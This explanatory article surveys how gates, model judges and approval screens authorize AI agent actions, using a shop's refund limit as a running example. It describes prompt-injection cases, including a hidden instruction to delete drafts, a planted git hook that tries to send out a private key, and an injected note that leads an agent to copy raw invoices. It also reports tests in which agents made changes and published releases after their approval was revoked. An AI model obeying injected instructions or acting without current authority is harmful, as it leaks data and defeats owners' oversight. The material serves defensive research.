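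Two actions can conflict even when they change different records. In Peng and Wu's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day when two members each transfer 1 credit from their own accounts. Software that checks only the accounts finds no conflict because the transfers involve different ones, but together they bring the team's spending to 11 credits, which is over its daily limit.

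Agents tend to lengthen the time between a policy check and the action's effect. An action may sit in a queue, pass to another agent or wait an hour for a manager's approval, and the facts can change before it takes effect.

### Three repairs for the two refunds

The simplest repair joins the check and the update in one atomic operation, meaning one that no other operation can interrupt. With *R* for the recorded total and *a* for the amount, the database carries out this instruction as a single step:

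$$\text{if } R + a \le 1000 \text{ then } R \leftarrow R + a, \text{ otherwise deny}$$

If Ana's refund is processed first, *R* rises from 960 to 990. Ben's refund would then bring *R* to 1,020, so the gate denies it. If Ben's is processed first, he is paid and Ana is not, and the limit still holds.

This counts the refund before the payment service has paid it. If the payment then fails, the total is £30 too high for the rest of the day. A reservation avoids this by recording promised money separately from paid money:

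$$\text{available} = \text{limit} - \text{paid} - \text{reserved}$$

1. At the start, the shop has paid £960 and reserved nothing, so £40 is available.
2. The gate reserves £30 for Ana, which leaves £10.
3. Ben asks for £30, and the gate denies it.
4. If the payment service confirms Ana's refund, the gate moves her £30 from "reserved" to "paid". If the payment fails, the gate releases the £30 and Ben can try again.

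Step 2 has to be atomic too, or two reservations could race just as the refunds did. A reservation also needs a way to end, because a program that crashes after step 2 would otherwise block £30 all day. Releasing it after a fixed time is risky if the payment was only slow, so the shop should first check the payment's status in the payment service.

A gate can set aside an amount, but not an approval or a halt flag. A manager may withdraw the approval, or a supervisor may set the flag, seconds after the gate has allowed a refund. The fix is to check again at the commit point, the last moment when the system can still withhold the effect. A program locks the relevant records, rereads the halt flag, the approval and the total, applies the effect, updates the records and releases the lock. Without the lock, a second check only shortens the gap between check and effect, so the gate could reread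 the total just before each payment in the table above and still allow both.

### MasuGate and policy-state serializability

A developer could build these repairs into every tool by hand. Peng and Wu's MasuGate, a research prototype from August 2026, provides them in a layer between the policy and the database, so policy writers don't have to implement them.

The design aims at a condition called policy-state serializability. Actions may overlap in any way, as long as someone could afterwards arrange them in a single line in which every decision was right for the state just before it. For action *i* in that line, let $S_i$ be the facts that policies can read, $q_i$ the request, $Q_i$ the lookup that fetches the relevant facts, $P_i$ the policy and $E_i$ the effect:

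$$d_i = P_i(q_i,\, Q_i(S_i, q_i)) \qquad\qquad S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E_i(S_i, q_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow} \\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny} \end{cases}$$

The line must produce the same effects and final state as the real events. If one action finished before another began, it must also come earlier in the line.

The two refunds fail this test. If Ana goes first, the policy allows her refund at £960 and must deny Ben's at £990, but the gate allowed both. Putting Ben first leads to the same contradiction, so no line matches what happened. If the gate had allowed one refund and denied the other, a valid line would exist even if the requests had overlapped.

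#### The contract with the provider of the state

One lock around the whole system would satisfy the condition, but a refund in Leeds would then wait for an unrelated one in Bristol. To avoid this, MasuGate needs information about which actions can affect each other. This comes from the provider, the trusted component that stores the facts and carries out the effects. The provider's contract lists the facts that policies may read and the effects that agents may request, each with one or more scopes. A scope is a name for a piece of state that MasuGate can lock.

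In the shop, the fact "refunds so far today" and the effect "issue a refund" would both have the scope "refund total, this shop, this date". Ana's and Ben's refunds share that scope, so MasuGate evaluates the policy and commits the effect for one before it starts on the other. A refund at another branch with its own limit has a different scope and doesn't have to wait.

The contract is sound if an action's scopes cover everything its policy reads ($R^P$) and everything its effect reads or writes ($R^E$ and $W^E$):

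$$R_i^P \cup R_i^E \cup W_i^E \subseteq \text{scopes}_i$$

Listing too many scopes in a tool's contract only slows the system, but leaving one out breaks the guarantee without causing an error. If store credit counts towards the limit and the credit tool's contract omits the refund total, MasuGate will process a credit and a refund at the same time, and together they can exceed the limit. Peng and Wu's proof assumes that contracts are sound and that nobody changes the state by another route, such as an administrator's script that edits the total directly.

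The contract also lets the shop change a policy without touching the code that moves money. Peng and Wu made five changes to a sample budget policy, including a new limit per agent and a longer time window. With MasuGate, the changes required editing 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code. When the policy was written into the transaction, all 22 edited lines were in trusted code. The programs were very small, so these counts are only a rough guide.

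#### When the approval takes an hour

Suppose Ana's refund needs a manager's approval, and Ben's £30 refund goes through while the manager is deciding. If the gate rechecks the limit after the manager approves, it has to deny Ana's refund. This enforces the limit but wastes the manager's decision.

Peng and Wu compared four ways of handling the wait for approval. In the test, one transfer waited about a second while 16 unrelated transfers and one transfer competing for the same budget arrived.

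| Method | Approved transfer | Unrelated transfers finished during the wait | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the whole system | goes ahead | 0 of 16 | waits |
| Check again after the approval | denied | 16 of 16 | goes ahead |
| Lock only the affected budget | goes ahead | 16 of 16 | waits about a second, then denied |
| Reserve the amount | goes ahead | 16 of 16 | denied at once |

Reservations did best but slowed down under load. With 64 clients working on the budgets of 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait, compared with 18.0% when MasuGate checked again instead. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to queueing and database overhead in the prototype. With eight teams or fewer, every unrelated transfer finished in time under both methods.

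#### Comparison with request-time policy engines

Many policy engines base their decisions on whatever facts arrive with the request. Peng and Wu tested one of them, AWS's Cedar, with 256 transfers competing for a budget that had room for 50. For each transfer, the application looked up the spending, passed the figure to Cedar and made the transfer if Cedar allowed it. On average, 80.8 transfers went through, compared with exactly 50 with MasuGate.

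Cedar correctly evaluated the figures it received, but they were out of date by the time the application acted on them. A single global lock and a hand-written transaction also let through exactly 50, so the improvement comes from joining the decision to the effect, which MasuGate is one way to do. MasuGate is faster than the global lock when actions take time. With 10 milliseconds of work inside the protected step, it completed 86.4 operations a second, compared with 52.7 for the global lock. With no such work, the global lock was slightly faster.

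A second comparison used simulated purchasing. In each run, 256 workflows chose items, waited for "reasoning" or approval, and placed orders subject to limits on agent costs, team budgets and stock. Peng and Wu ran the workflows through Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and through Omnigent, another system for applying policies to agents.

| System | Orders placed | Still valid when placed | Placed on outdated facts |
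|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |

The figures are averages over five runs. Microsoft's toolkit already had the right fix for the state it controlled. Its guard for agent costs checks and charges the budget in one atomic step, and the agents never exceeded that limit. The violations were in team budgets and stock, which the application kept in a separate database.

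Peng and Wu designed these workloads to produce conflicts. Half the workflows competed for teams and items in short supply, and the busiest team had room for only one order. They used scripts instead of language models. The results show that the failure can happen and that MasuGate prevents it, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary company.

The main limitation for the shop is that MasuGate's prototype protects effects inside a database, while a refund happens at an outside payment service. The shop cannot lock another company's system, so its commit point is when the proxy sends the request. Peng and Wu outline a protocol for this case and leave building it to future work. The gate would reserve the money, save a lasting record of the intended payment and send the request with a unique identifier so that a retry cannot pay twice. It would then use up or release the reservation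 depending on what the payment service reports, or set it aside for investigation if the outcome is unclear.

### Commit-time authorization

Serializability ensures that a decision fits the latest facts, but an approval must also cover the exact action that is about to happen. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), first published in July, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization, which requires at least one complete and current justification to authorize the exact effect at the commit point. The sink, which is the component that makes an effect durable (such as a database or a payment service), enforces the rule.

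A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the sink must establish | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | a trusted issuer gave permission for this effect and has not withdrawn it | the manager's approval of the refund |
| Premise | the facts behind the permission still hold | the order is still at the version the manager saw |
| Dependency | the steps that had to come first are complete | the warehouse has inspected the returned goods |
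| Binding | the request matches what the permission covers | the order, the amount and the card are the same |
| Eligibility | the route by which the request arrived is still valid | nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and may leave out the others where they do not apply.

Services often make a narrower check, accepting a change only if the record is still at the version the caller last read. This catches edits to the record, but if the manager withdraws her approval and nobody edits the order, the order's version stays the same and the check still passes.

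#### An approval that nobody gave

Confirming that each kind of evidence is current isn't enough, as Santos-Grueiro shows with a support ticket that changes between two approvals. Approval 3 allows a change to the ticket at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. Approval 4 allows the change at version 8, but its owner later revokes the approval.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
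|---|---|---|
| Ticket version it was given for | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval still in force? | yes | no |
| Is that version still current? | no | yes |

A gate that checks each item of evidence separately first checks for an approval in force and finds approval 3. It then checks for evidence that names the current version of the ticket and finds the evidence issued with approval 4. Both items are genuine and current, so the gate allows the change, even though the only person whose approval still stands agreed to a different version.

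In the shop, version 7 of an order might show that the goods came back, and version 8 might show that the box was empty. One manager approved the refund at version 7. Another approved it at version 8 as a goodwill gesture, then changed their mind. The item-by-item gate would still pay the refund, even though no manager now wants to refund an empty box.

The mistake comes down to the order of two logical quantifiers. Let *J* range over the justifications on offer and *s* over the kinds of evidence required, with $J_s$ as the evidence of kind *s* issued for *J*:

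$$\text{commit-time authorization:}\quad \exists J\; \forall s\;\; \text{valid}(J_s)$$
$$\text{item-by-item check:}\quad \forall s\; \exists J\;\; \text{valid}(J_s)$$

The rule requires a single justification that is valid throughout, but the item-by-item check accepts a different justification for each item. To enforce the rule, each issuer signs its evidence together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the gate rejects any set of evidence with differing identifiers.

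The rule does not invalidate approvals unnecessarily. For example, if two managers each approve the refund at version 8 and one withdraws, the other's approval is still complete and the refund can go ahead.

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that the item-by-item check can fail even when every issuer is honest, and that the full rule prevents this. The proof of the full rule assumes that issuers are honest, that no two justifications share an identifier, and that the policy requires a premise. So far, the mixture has appeared only in constructed cases, and none of the real incidents Santos-Grueiro collected involved it.

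#### CommitGate, and approvals kept in another service

Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, gathers the signed evidence and looks for one complete justification. Its decision is provisional because the sink validates the evidence again in the same locked step that applies the effect. Withdrawing an approval between the decision and that step therefore still stops the action.

This works when one database contains both the approval and the record that will change. If they belong to separate services, no single lock covers them. In 300 runs with an approval service and a ticket service, Santos-Grueiro left the ticket unchanged and varied only the approval:

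| Check | Approval replaced before the final check | Approval revoked after the final check |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version only | change applied | change applied |
| Read both services again, without a shared lock | refused | change applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | refused | refused |

The reservation is a permission that the approval service issues for one exact change. It works once and expires soon, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the change.

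Once issued, it can outlive the approval behind it. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, and the ticket service still accepted the reservation until tick 12. In general, if a reservation lasts for a time $\tau$ and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the true time, the ticket service can accept it for at most

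$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the approval service issues it. A shorter lifetime makes revocation take effect sooner, but more legitimate actions then run out of time. In a desktop test with 16 workers sharing one program, almost nothing finished within 100 milliseconds. With a separate program for each worker on cloud machines, more than 95% did, provided the workers were changing different records.

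When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its change raised the version number and invalidated the other 15 permissions. A longer lifetime would not have prevented this. Version checks are therefore a poor fit for the shop's running total, which changes with every refund. Ana's refund would invalidate the permission for Ben's even if the shop had paid out only £100 that day. An atomic update avoids this because it checks whether the money is available, not whether the total has changed.

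### Seventeen security advisories

To see whether approvals fail like this in products that people use, Santos-Grueiro collected security advisories for three agent products. Seventeen met selection criteria set in advance, with thirteen for OpenClaw, two for Cursor and two for Claude Code. The vendors have fixed the flaws described in all seventeen.

In five cases, something changed between the approval and the action. For example, if an OpenClaw user approved a script and someone then rewrote it, the agent would still run it. In another, a queued action went ahead after the operator had tightened the policy.

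In the other twelve, nothing had changed. The approval simply did not cover what the product did:

- Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments.
- OpenClaw could treat approval of a file transfer on one machine as approval for another machine.
- Claude Code could install the latest version from a branch when the user had approved a plugin at one fixed version.

Checking more often would not have helped in these twelve cases, because the approval was incomplete from the start. The repairs either made the approval more specific or compared the action with it in more detail. The collection cannot show how common such faults are, since it contains only published and repaired cases, most of them from one product.

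The widely used frameworks LangChain and OpenHands also leave the gap open, because they run an approved call without rereading the approval or the outside state. In one LangChain test, Santos-Grueiro changed the facts between the approval and the action, and LangChain carried out all 28 resulting changes without authority. An added check refused all 28. The models could not have prevented the unauthorized changes, because LangChain gave them no turn between the approval and the action.

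The added check also refused some harmless actions. Its policy tied each approval to the whole record, so an edit to an unrelated field invalidated the approval. A developer can tie the approval to only the relevant fields, but then has to know which fields those are.

### Do agents notice that an approval has gone?

A check at the sink would matter less if agents reliably noticed such changes and stopped. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on small test services and told them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

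| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused the remaining runs, so its results are harder to compare with the others.

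A notice almost eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. It helped Qwen less, partly because in 12 of its 15 failures Qwen had sent the change before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

Some failures were unavoidable without a signal because the agent could not find out that the owner had withdrawn the approval. Other changes were visible to any agent that reread the record, but of 14 such cases, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the action without authority in 8 and Sonnet in 9. The shop should send its agents notices to prevent wasted work, and keep the check at the sink to catch changes made after the agent last reads the record.

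Ordinary test scores can hide the failure. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission just before the agent changed the customer's account. Four of the models made the change in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark's scorer gave all of those runs full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

#### Twelve revoked releases

In a further experiment with a longer job, agents running on OpenHands fixed known bugs in a software library, tested the fix and published it to production. In some runs, the release service revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval.

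GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet attempted 12 releases between them after the approval was no longer valid. One version of the release service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state and published all 12. The protected version also checked the approval in the same transaction and published none. In the runs where the approval was still valid, the protected version published all 12 releases, so the extra check did not block legitimate work. After a refusal, the agents mostly moved to a separately approved test area named in their instructions. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

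The first result was certain once the agents tried to publish, because a service that never checks the approval cannot refuse a revoked one. The experiment does show that capable agents try to publish after an approval has been revoked. None of the three models looked up the approval's status before its first attempt. All the code passed its tests, so a quality check would not have stopped the releases either.

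#### The added delay

Compared with a simpler authorizer that used the same evidence, reservations and final check, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and, on average, less than a millisecond to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. This difference is the time added by CommitGate's general-purpose evaluator. The time spent checking at the commit point is included in the complete path for both systems. A sink that enforced the whole rule by itself was as safe as CommitGate in the tests. A business that keeps its approvals and totals in one database could write the check there and do without CommitGate.

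A less favourable result comes from the paper on BSC-R, a competing design. According to Santos-Grueiro, that paper reports 44.5% invalid commits for its own reimplementation of an earlier version of CommitGate. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink, and that the tests also covered properties CommitGate does not claim to enforce.

### Authority epochs

Checking all the evidence again for every queued action can be slow, especially when copies of an old permission sit in several queues and caches. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a version number, called an authority epoch, to cancel them all at once. The system keeps a current epoch *n* for each agent and stamps it on every permission it issues. When the agent's authority changes in any respect, *n* goes up by one. The component that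 carries out an action *q* compares the stamp $n_q$ with the current number:

$$n_q \ne n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{reject } q$$

In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. The system then lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence about the agent or the market, and the epoch becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it because the epoch stamped on its permission no longer matches the current one. Nobody edited the policy, so a system that cancelled permissions only after policy edits would have placed the order.

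A rejected action may still be allowed under the current rules. If the shop lowers its agent's limit for a single refund from £100 to £50, a queued £30 refund is still within the limit, but its stamp is old, so it has to go through the gate again. Shajari's prototype has one epoch for all of an agent's permissions, so even a change to the agent's email permission would send the £30 refund back to the gate.

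An epoch can also stay the same when an individual permission changes. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer clears one order for $8,000 and then withdraws the clearance. The agent's general authority hasn't changed, so the epoch doesn't change and the order's stamp still matches. Shajari proposes a second version number for the facts behind individual permissions, but the prototype does not include it.

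As with any check made before the effect, an epoch that matches when a worker reads it can change before the payment leaves, unless the comparison and the effect are one atomic step. The worker may also be reading an old copy of the epoch. Shajari proposes limiting the age of copies and refusing the action, or authorizing it again from scratch, when the worker cannot confirm the current epoch in time. Shajari tested stale orders only at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker and did not evaluate the stronger protection at the point of effect.

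Even a perfectly enforced epoch changes only when the system records an event. If the shop's finance manager decides at 2:00 to stop all refunds over £50 and somebody enters the decision at 2:20, every refund in those twenty minutes still has a matching stamp. A lock, a reservation or a fresh check at the commit point would also let them through, because each relies on the same records. The shop can shorten the delay by letting the manager enter the change herself, on a page that updates the limit and the epoch together.

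## Model judges and human approval for cases that rules cannot settle

Suppose a customer has sent back a lamp and a kettle, each worth £30, and writes to ask for a refund on the lamp and a replacement for the kettle. The agent proposes refunding both. The warehouse has both items, the day's total is low and nobody has set the halt flag, so every record supports both refunds. The kettle refund is still wrong, because she asked for a replacement.

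The shop's mail system stored her request, but a rule can't compare a message with a refund the way it compares a total with a limit, because somebody first has to work out what the message means. Coding agents raise the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

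A gate can put questions that rules cannot settle to a language model or a person. Both make mistakes that a comparison of two numbers does not, so the builder has to decide how much depends on their answers.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, use a language model to judge an agent's tool calls. A company's legal or compliance team writes the rules in plain language. A gateway intercepts each response from the agent's model and sends any proposed tool call to the judge. Google Cloud lists the judge's inputs as the user's current request, the rules, the available tools, the conversation so far and the proposed calls.

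The judge checks whether the call matches the user's request and whether it complies with the rules. The system has no "hold" verdict and replaces a call that fails either check with a denial message, so the call never runs.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example, a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's one rule lets it send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

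A fixed rule could settle the two emails if the results carried a label. A model judge can help with the deletion, which is harder for a rule to settle because the user might well ask the agent to delete drafts on another day.

A model judge adds less to rules about amounts. Google advises administrators to write exact limits, such as $50 or 72 hours, because the model handles them better than words like "reasonable". But ordinary code can check an exact limit without error, and can read a running total that is not in the conversation. So the shop should keep its £1,000 limit in code.

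Google warns that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. It recommends using the judge alongside other controls and starting in a dry-run mode, which logs verdicts without blocking anything. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* sets the gateway to fail closed if it cannot reach the judge. That setting does not help with calls that the gateway never sends to the judge. The gateway calls the judge only when the address of the model request matches a configured pattern, and the judge cannot evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece.

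### An approval that exists only in the conversation

In an example from Google Cloud, a model judge must determine whether a manager has explicitly approved a marketing campaign before an agent can start it. The user asks the agent to start a campaign, and the judge denies the call because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that a named vice president reviewed the plan and approved the $50,000 budget. The agent proposes the campaign again, with the vice president's address in an "approval" field, and the judge allows it.

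The judge checked only that the conversation contained a statement about an approval, and the field records that statement. Nobody confirmed the approval with the vice president. Under the same rule, a customer in the shop could approve her own refund by writing that a manager had agreed to it.

This gate fails the independence test because its verdict could depend on what the user wrote in the chat, even with the "approval" field filled in from the start. Any judge of intent must fail this test, because it has to read the user's request, which is in the conversation. Without the request, it could not tell whether the user meant the lamp or the kettle.

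The tighten-only rule should also apply to the judge's verdict. The judge can then stop the kettle refund but can't supply a missing approval. Google's design allows this because the judge adds to a company's access controls and does not override them. The marketing example is unsafe because no other control checks whether the approval exists.

Google also advises administrators to put facts that a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's instructions. Like any rule in a prompt, that copy can become outdated, and the judge may then allow the results to be released too early.

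Checking an action against the user's intent also helps only that user. In Google's finance example, the user works for the company that wrote the rules. The shop's user is a customer, and a judge that compares an £80 refund with her request will find that they match. This check protects her from the agent's mistakes, but the shop still needs its own records to tell whether she is owed the refund.

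### How often do such judges make mistakes?

Google doesn't quantify its warning, but Anthropic has published error rates for Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether. Auto Mode's judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve something, and removes tool results because injected instructions usually arrive in them.

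A judge that reads only the agent's tool calls is closer to a gate that ignores the agent's claims. In Anthropic's tests, this version missed the fewest overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user authorized, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the judge worse at catching overeager actions.

The judge makes a quick first pass that leans towards blocking, then a slower second pass that re-examines only what the first one flagged.

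| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 generated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change), and the judge took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Checking for a stored approval of the specific action would settle whether the user had consented, without interpretation.

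Verdicts that vary also give an agent a reason to try again. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is

$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%$$

A judge that recognizes a dangerous command once will usually recognize it again, so real attempts are not independent. Auto Mode still limits the risk from repeated attempts by stopping the agent and asking the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

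Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the judge with harmful actions inserted into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in Auto Mode. This is weak evidence of the judge's effect, because only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

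Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse figure from a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running computer systems, in which Auto Mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which Auto Mode allows without consulting the judge, so some of the misses were failures of complete mediation. By contrast, Sistla and colleagues found that Auto Mode caught between 82% and 99% of harmful runs. The rate depends so heavily on the cases tested that an organization can't assume any of these figures applies to its own use.

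### Kairos decides after it has more evidence

Google's judge and Auto Mode both decide before the action runs, when there may be little evidence. Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos, a research system from October 2026, to wait before deciding. In their example, an agent is setting up a code project for a user named Alice, and a guide written by an attacker includes an instruction to install a hook, a script that here runs automatically whenever someone saves a change to the project's history. Refusing all hooks would break ordinary work, since legitimate guides also include them, but allowing them all would leave the attacker's script in the project.

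For each effect that would leave the agent's virtual machine, Kairos applies a fixed policy with three possible results:

1. It refuses the effect if a rule forbids it.
2. It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as an address or a command, come from a trusted source and the policy permits its data to go to that destination.
3. It defers everything else.

The agent keeps working after a deferral. Kairos puts the agent's file changes in a staged copy that only the agent can see. If the agent sends a request that would change something on another system, Kairos holds the request and returns a stand-in reply. Kairos can't defer a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the page, so a judge decides before the request goes out.

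In Alice's project, Kairos defers the hook and writes it to the staged copy. When the agent saves a change, the hook runs and tries to send out Alice's private key, but the policy blocks the transfer. The judge now has evidence of what the hook does, so it rejects the hook, and Kairos discards the staged change. Tether also discards staged changes, but it decides at the end of each command, whereas Kairos can wait through several commands before deciding.

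Kairos must settle a deferral before anything that depends on it leaves the machine, and no later than the end of the task. If the shop's agent had a refund on hold, it could look up the customer's next question, but it could not tell her by email that the money was on its way.

The judge can be a person or a language model. It receives the user's task, the policy, the deferred effects, the origin of their values, and the history that Kairos recorded. It can release only what the policy deferred and can't override a refusal. Kairos treats a failed or unreadable answer from the judge as a refusal. The judge must also read the untrusted material behind a deferral, so an attacker can still try to persuade it. Hempel and colleagues therefore guarantee that no effect leaves before a decision, but not that every decision is right.

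### Why withholding enforces more than stopping

There is a mathematical reason to give a monitor a third option. Hempel and colleagues draw on Schneider's work from 2000 on security automata, which model monitors that watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which a violation is final, so nothing that happens later can repair it. With *P* for the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ for the run so far and $\tau$ for any continuation:

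$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma\tau \notin P \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

The shop's £1,000 daily limit is a safety property, because once the shop has paid out £1,040, no later refund can bring the day's total back under the limit. A rule that every refund must have an entry in the accounts is not a safety property, because an agent that pays first breaks the rule only until it writes the entry.

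If a monitor can only stop the agent, stopping it at the refund blocks honest work. But if the monitor allows the payment and the agent then crashes, the shop has a refund without an entry.

Edit automata, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, can also suppress an action and insert it later. Here is how one would handle the rule:

| What the agent does | What the monitor lets out | Is the outside record acceptable? |
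|---|---|---|
| Proposes the refund | nothing yet | yes |
| Proposes the entry | the refund, then the entry | yes |
| Crashes before proposing the entry | nothing | yes |

The monitor treats "refund, then entry" as a single unit, so the shop is never left with only half of it done. This works only if the agent can write the entry before the payment happens. If the entry needs a receipt number from the payment service, the monitor can't hold the refund until the entry is written.

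### Kairos on AgentDojo

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on the 97 tasks and 629 injection attempts in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for FORGE. The agent and the judge both used GPT-4.1. In the strict version, Kairos refused everything that the policy would otherwise have deferred. For comparison, Progent restricts tool calls with rules that a model derives from the task, and CaMeL runs a plan fixed before the agent reads any untrusted data.

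| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed during attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 59.8% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 57.6% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 40.7% | 38.0% |
| Kairos, strict | about the same as full Kairos | 34.7% | 42.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 69.5% | 85.1% |

Kairos completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, while a version that refused every deferral completed 42.7%. Refusing deferrals did not measurably reduce successful attacks, so the policy provided the security in this test, and waiting and judging allowed more tasks to be completed. When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the judge released all but one of the rest.

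The agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% with no defense. The difference is roughly two tasks, and the researchers ran each version only once, so the result doesn't show that Kairos improves an agent.

AgentDojo's attacks also suit the policy because an injection usually supplies its own address or account number, which no trusted source contains. The researchers assume that the agent does not disguise values, for example by encoding a password before sending it. The benchmark also simulates its tools in memory, so an adapter translated tool calls into events for Kairos. The experiment therefore tested Kairos's decisions, but not whether the virtual machine catches every effect.

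When another model rewrote the injections over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% without the defence. The successful injections exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Auto Mode's judge made a similar error when it inferred consent that the user had not given.

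Waiting makes agents less likely to finish longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. But agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks, compared with 55.5% without protection, because later steps often needed the real result of a held effect. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

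### What an approver has to see

Some decisions need a person's approval, however good the model judge is. A model may predict that the refunds manager would approve an £80 refund, but the shop gave her, not the model, the authority to approve it. Her approval protects the shop only if she can tell what she is approving.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 31 of these, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" does not show what the script will do.

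The missing information may also lie several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

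Their solution is a screen that shows the user's restriction in its original words, the exact action, one statement of its combined effect, and links to the events behind that statement. The facts come from a trusted recorder, not from the agent's account of its work.

They tested it with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
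|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but this may be chance, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the new screen did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 requests with each.

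The participants saw correct statements, but a real system would have to produce those statements itself. In a separate test, the monitor behind the screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the reviewer gets no warning when it misses one.

For the £80 refund, the manager's page should show the order, the amount, the card, the day's total and the return record, all read from the shop's systems. The page can include the customer's explanation if it is labelled as hers.

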